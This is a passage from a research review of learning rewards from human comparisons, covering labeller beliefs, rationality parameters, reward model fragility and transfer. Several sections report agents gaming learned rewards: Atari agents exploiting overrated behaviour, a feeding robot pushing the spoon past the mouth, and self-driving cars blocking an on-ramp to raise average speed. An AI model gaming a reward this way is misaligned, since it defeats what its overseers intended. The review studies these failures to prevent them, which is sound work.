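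Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of these to get three groups of 46. They analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence. Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash will give the more cautious answers roughly two times out of three. The control group didn't differ significantly from either group.

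The crash video may have changed not only people's beliefs about this particular car but also how cautious they were about driving in general. To check, Dandekar and colleagues asked the two groups that saw videos which skills the car should learn, and had GPT-4 score the answers for safety. Scores were lower after the crash video. That fits a change in beliefs about the car, but people who had just been reminded of accidents might also have written more about safety.

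According to the theory, labellers should hold whatever beliefs about the agent's abilities lead them to give the labels that train the best agent. If labels are unlimited and free of errors and the agent can learn to drive perfectly, labellers should assume perfect driving. Otherwise they should judge by what the agent will actually be able to do. Dandekar and colleagues prove that misjudging the value of one action by $\delta$ lowers the agent's expected return by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. This guarantee is loose, since the bound is $100\,\delta$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. It also covers only error-free comparisons of single actions, by an agent that stores a separate choice for every situation.

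A simulation on a small grid with cliffs gives a better idea of the likely effect. A script labelled the clips assuming the agent would act at random some of the time, and the trained agent then acted at random at its own rate. The table shows average returns.

| Randomness the labeller assumed | Agent never random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
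| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best when the labeller correctly assumed how much control the agent had. The agent that acted at random 10% of the time did better when the labeller assumed perfect control. The perfect agent scored 4.4 to 6.2 points lower when the labeller underestimated its control, while the clumsiest agent scored 0.8 to 3.6 points lower when the labeller overestimated its control, so these results do not support always assuming poor control.

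Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the agent's known limits and regularly showing them its current behaviour. Online training already does some of this, since the clips come from the current agent. The examples have to be representative, because showing only crashes or only perfect drives could sway people's answers.

### Can researchers change how people answer?

Researchers can also help people make choices that fit an existing formula, rather than look for a new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery task. They taught every participant the rewards for moves, coins and the destination, so they could check each answer against both models. Then they changed what people saw, what they were taught or which question they were asked, and compared the results with a control group.

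| What changed | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each clip's return or regret appeared on screen | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| People learned to calculate return or regret | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| The same training, then a different task | 10 | Clear | None |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

Showing people the numbers works, but it requires a known reward function, which makes their labels unnecessary. Training people or changing the wording of the question is more practical. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage adding up rewards, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage judging by regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

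Training people to use regret didn't carry over to a new task with a spaceship. Participants said they struggled to stay focused, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired them out. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already followed the regret model more closely than trained people followed the summed-reward model.

Answers that fit the assumed formula better don't always produce a better reward function. After people learned to add up rewards in the delivery task, their answers matched the summed-reward model much more closely, but the reward functions fitted to those answers led to good driving less often than the ones fitted to the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to summed rewards leaving parts of the reward function undetermined. For example, the van loses 1 for every move, and comparing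 the summed rewards of two equally long clips can't reveal that penalty. Comparing their regret can, because a wasted move leaves the van farther from its destination than it could have been.

A later test added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. Rewording the question had no significant effect in the intended direction in that test. A question meant to make people think about the van's prospects ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") shifted their choices significantly towards regret instead. Wording matters, but with nine or ten people per group, these experiments are too small to show which question to use for Atari or a driving simulator.

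### How consistent should the program assume people are?

Whichever quantity people compare, the program also needs to know how reliably they pick the better clip. Many studies add a rationality parameter $\beta$ to the formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_A - R_B)}}$$

At $\beta = 0$ people choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the clip with the higher return. Most studies set $\beta$ to 1 or another fixed value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead estimate it in a calibration phase. They give people a known reward function, ask them to answer as if it were their own, and pick the $\beta$ that makes the answers most likely. If the returns in a pair differ by 2 and people choose the better clip 88% of the time, $\beta$ is about 1. If they choose it 73% of the time,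 $\beta$ is about 0.5.

Overestimating $\beta$ is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose someone mistakenly picks the worse option in a pair whose returns differ by 2. With $\beta = 1$, the true reward function gives that answer a 12% chance, so the function remains a candidate. With $\beta = 5$, the chance is 0.005%, so a single mistake nearly rules out the true function. Underestimating $\beta$ mostly makes the program learn more slowly from good answers, so Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when in doubt.

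In a test of calibration, seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions on a grid. Calibration helped with demonstrations, which were difficult because the controls were slippery. It made no real difference for comparisons, since people answered almost perfectly and the default value of 1 worked about as well. Calibration helped most when the program could choose between asking for a demonstration or a comparison, because it showed which answers were more reliable.

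For a neural network trained only on comparisons, $\beta$ matters even less, because doubling it has the same effect on the predictions as doubling every reward, and the network can learn rewards at any scale. $\beta$ becomes useful when the rewards have a fixed scale or when several people label clips with different amounts of care.

A single number such as $\beta$ can't describe every kind of human error. In simulations with demonstrations, fitting $\beta$ helped when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. In Pong, calibrating $\beta$ against the game's score would make a contractor who consistently preferred hitting the ball look unreliable, and the program would treat a clear preference as noise. Soft-TAC has the same limit, because it tolerates wrong labels only if people are right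 more often than wrong on every pair.

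## Does a learned reward still work for a new agent or in changed conditions?

A learned reward often doesn't work for a new agent or in changed conditions. In three of nine Atari games, new agents trained on a finished reward model did much worse than agents trained while the model was still being learned. The same happens with simulated robots. There is less evidence on changed conditions. In a racing game, a reward fitted to drives in 19 car models worked for 552 models, but nobody appears to have moved a reward fitted to human comparisons from one driving simulator to another.

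### How can a faulty reward train a good agent?

In online training, people label clips of whatever the current agent does. Suppose a reward model for driving wrongly gives a high reward for circling a roundabout. If the agent starts circling, labellers see clips of it and prefer other clips, so the next version of the model gives circling a lower reward. If the agent never circles, nobody labels that behaviour and the mistake stays in the model. The agent may still drive well, because the mistake only affects agents that try circling.

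The first agent also learned from a series of reward models, each fitted to clips of its behaviour at the time. The last model only has to maintain the performance of an agent that is already good, whereas a new agent starts from random behaviour and has to learn everything from that one model.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a method whose rewards fail with new agents has really learned a policy. That may be enough for someone who needs only the first agent and can discard the reward model, but not for someone who later wants to train a different network, use a stronger learning algorithm or drive on other roads.

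### Freezing the reward model in Atari

For each of their nine games, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agents did not score significantly higher than the original ones in any game, although a finished model should be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. They scored much lower in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games the predicted reward rose during training while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model rewarded too highly.

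The labels were almost certainly scripted, because each game had only one run with human labels and so there was no best run to choose. Human mistakes therefore can't explain the failures. All three are exploration games, so they probably have more situations that no labelled clip covers.

Agents in online training find such loopholes too. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. But once an exploit is common in the agent's play, it appears in the clips and labellers can rate it lower. The researchers found lasting exploitation only when labelling had stopped.

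The 2017 Pong agents that kept up endless rallies had a similar problem, because their reward model got no new labels as they improved. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* concludes that people generally need to keep giving feedback during training. Continued feedback helps produce one good agent, but it doesn't make the reward reusable, since the next agent may need labellers too.

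### Training the first agent for longer

McKinney and colleagues studied relearning in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that must run forwards. A script made 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, and the researchers varied only how long the first agent trained between rounds, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each model.

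When the first agent trained longer, its own return was higher, but the new agents' returns were lower. Choosing a setting by the first agent's return alone would have selected the one that produced the worst reward models.

The labelled clips may explain this result. With 1 million steps in total, the first agent improved slowly from round to round, so its clips ranged from poor running to good. With 8 million, it was soon running well, and most of the clips showed high returns. McKinney and colleagues think the reward model then fitted the differences between good runs and learned little about how to get from bad running to good. A new agent starts by flailing, so it would get the least useful guidance at that stage.

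The Pong agents lacked labels on good play and the new HalfCheetah agents lacked labels on bad running, so a reusable reward seems to need labels on both good and bad behavior. *Position* (2026) makes a similar argument about recent reward models for robots, which kept predicting high rewards while the robot was failing. The models' agreement with people's rankings also fell as tasks required finer movements or involved unstated constraints.

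The HalfCheetah result didn't hold in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent only has to reach one corner. There, training the first agent longer didn't noticeably hurt new agents, even though the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward eventually grew. McKinney and colleagues also say the failures in Atari may have a different cause.

### Does averaging several reward models help?

A second grid, 20 squares by 20, has two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent mostly stays there, so few labelled clips show the outer room, and the reward model's outputs for that room are based on little data. If the model assigns some part of the outer room a higher reward than any in the inner room, a new agent will go there.

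McKinney and colleagues compared a single reward model with the average of five, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons. The first agents did about equally well with either. With a single model, some new agents did much better than the first agent, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five models, every new agent did at least as well as the first agent it was compared with.

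Averaging works here because the models' guesses differ. Suppose one model's guesses for the outer room's 200 or so squares are independent and centre on zero with a standard deviation of 4, and the best square in the inner room gives 10. The highest of the 200 guesses is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, or 11, which is enough to make the agent leave the inner room. Averaging five independent models divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}$, to about 1.8, so the highest guess falls to about 5 and the agent stays in the inner room.

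Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the models share. If every labelled clip of fast driving also shows an empty road, all five models may learn to reward empty roads. The Atari test doesn't show how much averaging would help, because Ibarz and colleagues used a single network as the reward model.

### Features that only accompany good behaviour

A reward model suffers from causal confusion when it rewards something that merely correlates with good behaviour. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested for this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

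For each task, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward, then made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time to get runs of very different quality. A script compared every pair of runs, up to 52,326 pairs per task. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained new agents on it. They measured the model's accuracy on 1,770 pairs from separate runs. The table shows the results with the most data.

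| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The agents trained on the learned reward did learn to optimize it. On all three tasks, they scored higher on it than agents trained on the true reward did. In feeding, for example, they averaged 277 on the learned reward, compared with 124 for agents trained on the true reward. On the true reward, they averaged −27, compared with 129.

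In the feeding runs, the spoon always approached from in front of the face. If the mouth is at position 0 and the spoon moves towards it from position 30, a model can learn to reward either a smaller distance to the mouth or a smaller position value, and both rules fit every comparison. They differ only once the spoon passes the mouth, where the position is negative. The model had learned the second rule, so the robot tried to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the model gave a slight reward for fast rotation. This hardly mattered in the labelled runs, where the arm never rotated very fast, but the new agent folded its arm and spun.

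Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but helped much less with the other two tasks. Removing inputs unrelated to the true reward, such as joint angles, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. The driving studies that fitted weights on a few hand-picked features may therefore have an advantage over Atari reward models, which receive the whole screen, including its irrelevant parts.

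A short list of inputs can also leave out something that matters. When the reward model for the feeding task had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward learned to feed the person without seeing the food, so the missing information had harmed the reward model, not the agent's ability to do the task.

### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

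A reward model can predict almost every human choice and still train a useless agent. Accuracy is an average over the labelled clips, but the agent looks for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, even if that behaviour is rare in the clips.

Suppose 1% of clips show a car driving in the emergency lane, and a reward model wrongly rates these above all others. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such clip (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). If the model gets every other pair right, its accuracy is about 98%, but an agent that maximises the model's reward will drive in the emergency lane all the time.

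More generally, if a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of the clips, wrongly ranking it above everything else adds at most

$$2p(1-p)$$

to the error rate. A low enough error does rule out this mistake, but what counts as low enough depends on the rarest behaviour the agent might adopt. For a behaviour in one clip out of 10,000, the error has to be below 0.02%. A test would need about 15,000 comparisons to have a 95% chance of including even one relevant pair. Ordinary label noise would hide the mistake anyway. If a behaviour never appears in the clips, overrating it costs no accuracy at all.

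Human labels show the same gap between predictions and behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues fitted rewards for Lunar Lander to the 148 comparisons from their study and trained a new agent on each. The ten rewards fitted with cross-entropy all had a TAC between 0.80 and 0.85 on these comparisons. Their agents landed on the pad in 50% of runs on average, but the spread is so large that five of the agents must have succeeded practically every time and the other five practically never. The game's own reward had a TAC of only 0.62, and agents trained on it always succeeded. (The comparison favours the learned rewards, because they had been fitted to the same answers.)

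Measures of distance between rewards can mislead in the same way. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues fitted one reward model to error-free labels and another to labels with Bradley–Terry errors. Agents trained with the noisy-label model performed worse, yet on the labelled runs that model had the smaller EPIC distance from the true reward (0.136, against 0.165 for the model with error-free labels). On the behaviour that agents produced during training, it had the larger distance (0.164 against 0.130).

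The choice of test clips therefore matters. In research on language models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark can mislead, because during training the reward model scores the trained model's own answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on one outside benchmark correlated negatively with how well the resulting language models performed, and that accuracy on examples from the training set predicted performance better. For games and driving, the equivalent test would be to have people compare clips from the new agent and check whether the frozen reward model predicts their choices.

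### What labels from one road can't show

Even a reward that matches every possible comparison on one road may be wrong on another. For example, a reward might have weights on speed and on distance from other cars. Driving one unit faster always brings the agent two units closer to the next car on the first road, but four units closer on a narrower road. The table shows how much return an agent gains by driving one unit faster.

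| Weights (speed, distance) | First road | Narrower road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.0, 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

These two people's weights predict the same choices on the first road, so we can't distinguish them with any number of comparisons there. On the narrower road, one person wants the car to speed up and the other wants it to hold back.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If a second environment allows combinations of feature differences that the first can't produce, then some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first but not all from the second. It also matters which environment the labels come from. In one of their examples, labels from the first of two small grids give a reward that also works in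 the second, but labels from the second don't give a reward that works in the first.

They propose solving this with a program that chooses what a teacher should label. It works out what each environment could reveal about the weights, then repeatedly adds the environment that contributes the most new information. It picks feedback within the chosen environments in the same way. The researchers tried this on two families of 50 small grids, one family with lava, and kept 10 grids in each family for testing.

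With comparisons alone, rewards learned this way led to zero regret on the unseen ordinary grids and close to zero on the unseen lava grids. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to considerably more regret. The random method used slightly more environments (7.2 against 6.3 on the ordinary grids), so the advantage over random feedback came from choosing the right environments and asking better questions in them. Random comparisons worked poorly on the lava grids because the two runs in a pair rarely differed in whether the agent touched lava.

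The teacher in these tests already knows the true weights and never makes a mistake, so the results show what good teaching could achieve, which people may not match. Still, the proof gives a reason to collect labels on several roads before collecting more on the same one.

### New cars, tracks and traffic

The Gran Turismo 7 experiments are the best recent test of changed conditions in driving, since most of the car models never appeared in the labelled drives. The game's built-in drivers produced those drives. New agents trained with the Soft-TAC reward for fast driving had lap times that were on average 2.9% shorter than the built-in drivers' in the same cars, across all car models, compared with 0.9% for the default reward.

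This was a fairly easy transfer, though. The scripted labels set only the weight on progress, which means the same thing in every car. All the drives took place on the Sarthe circuit, which has long straights. Muslimani and colleagues also reused the fast-driving reward to train an agent on the Lago Maggiore track, which has complicated corners and changes in height. That tests whether the reward is specific to one track, but the goal of a time trial is to get round quickly on any track. The aggressive and timid rewards would be a harder test, because they weigh overtaking against collisions, and a narrow track changes the risk of each overtaking attempt.

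*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) covers ordinary traffic. Like the work of Cao and colleagues, it uses comparisons to correct an existing reward. In a motorway simulator, rewarding high average speed led self-driving cars to block an on-ramp so that other vehicles couldn't join. A script then compared runs of the current agent with runs of a second driver that imitated a few recordings of human driving.

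If the hand-written reward ranks two runs wrongly, the method tends to correct it by lowering the reward for the worse run rather than raising it for the better one. It mostly leaves the reward alone where it already ranks runs correctly. This targets the overrated behaviour that new agents would otherwise exploit.

New agents with different random starts learned reliably from the repaired rewards. Training them for longer than the original agents did no harm in the traffic simulator, but it eventually worsened the results in a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes. A relearning test can therefore give a good result because it stops too early. The new agents drove in the same simulated traffic system as the original ones, so the traffic result does not show whether the rewards would work on other roads.

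The evidence on changed conditions in games is still mostly anecdotal. For example, the 2017 Enduro agent had trouble when the background changed. Researchers could test whether the reward model caused this by running it on the same gameplay with only the background altered and checking whether its rewards changed.

Moving a reward between driving simulators should be easier than moving one between Atari games, because any driving simulator can calculate speed and distance, while a model fitted to images of Pong is useless in Breakout. The closest test so far is *DriveReward*, but its reward model predicted a rule-based score rather than people's choices.
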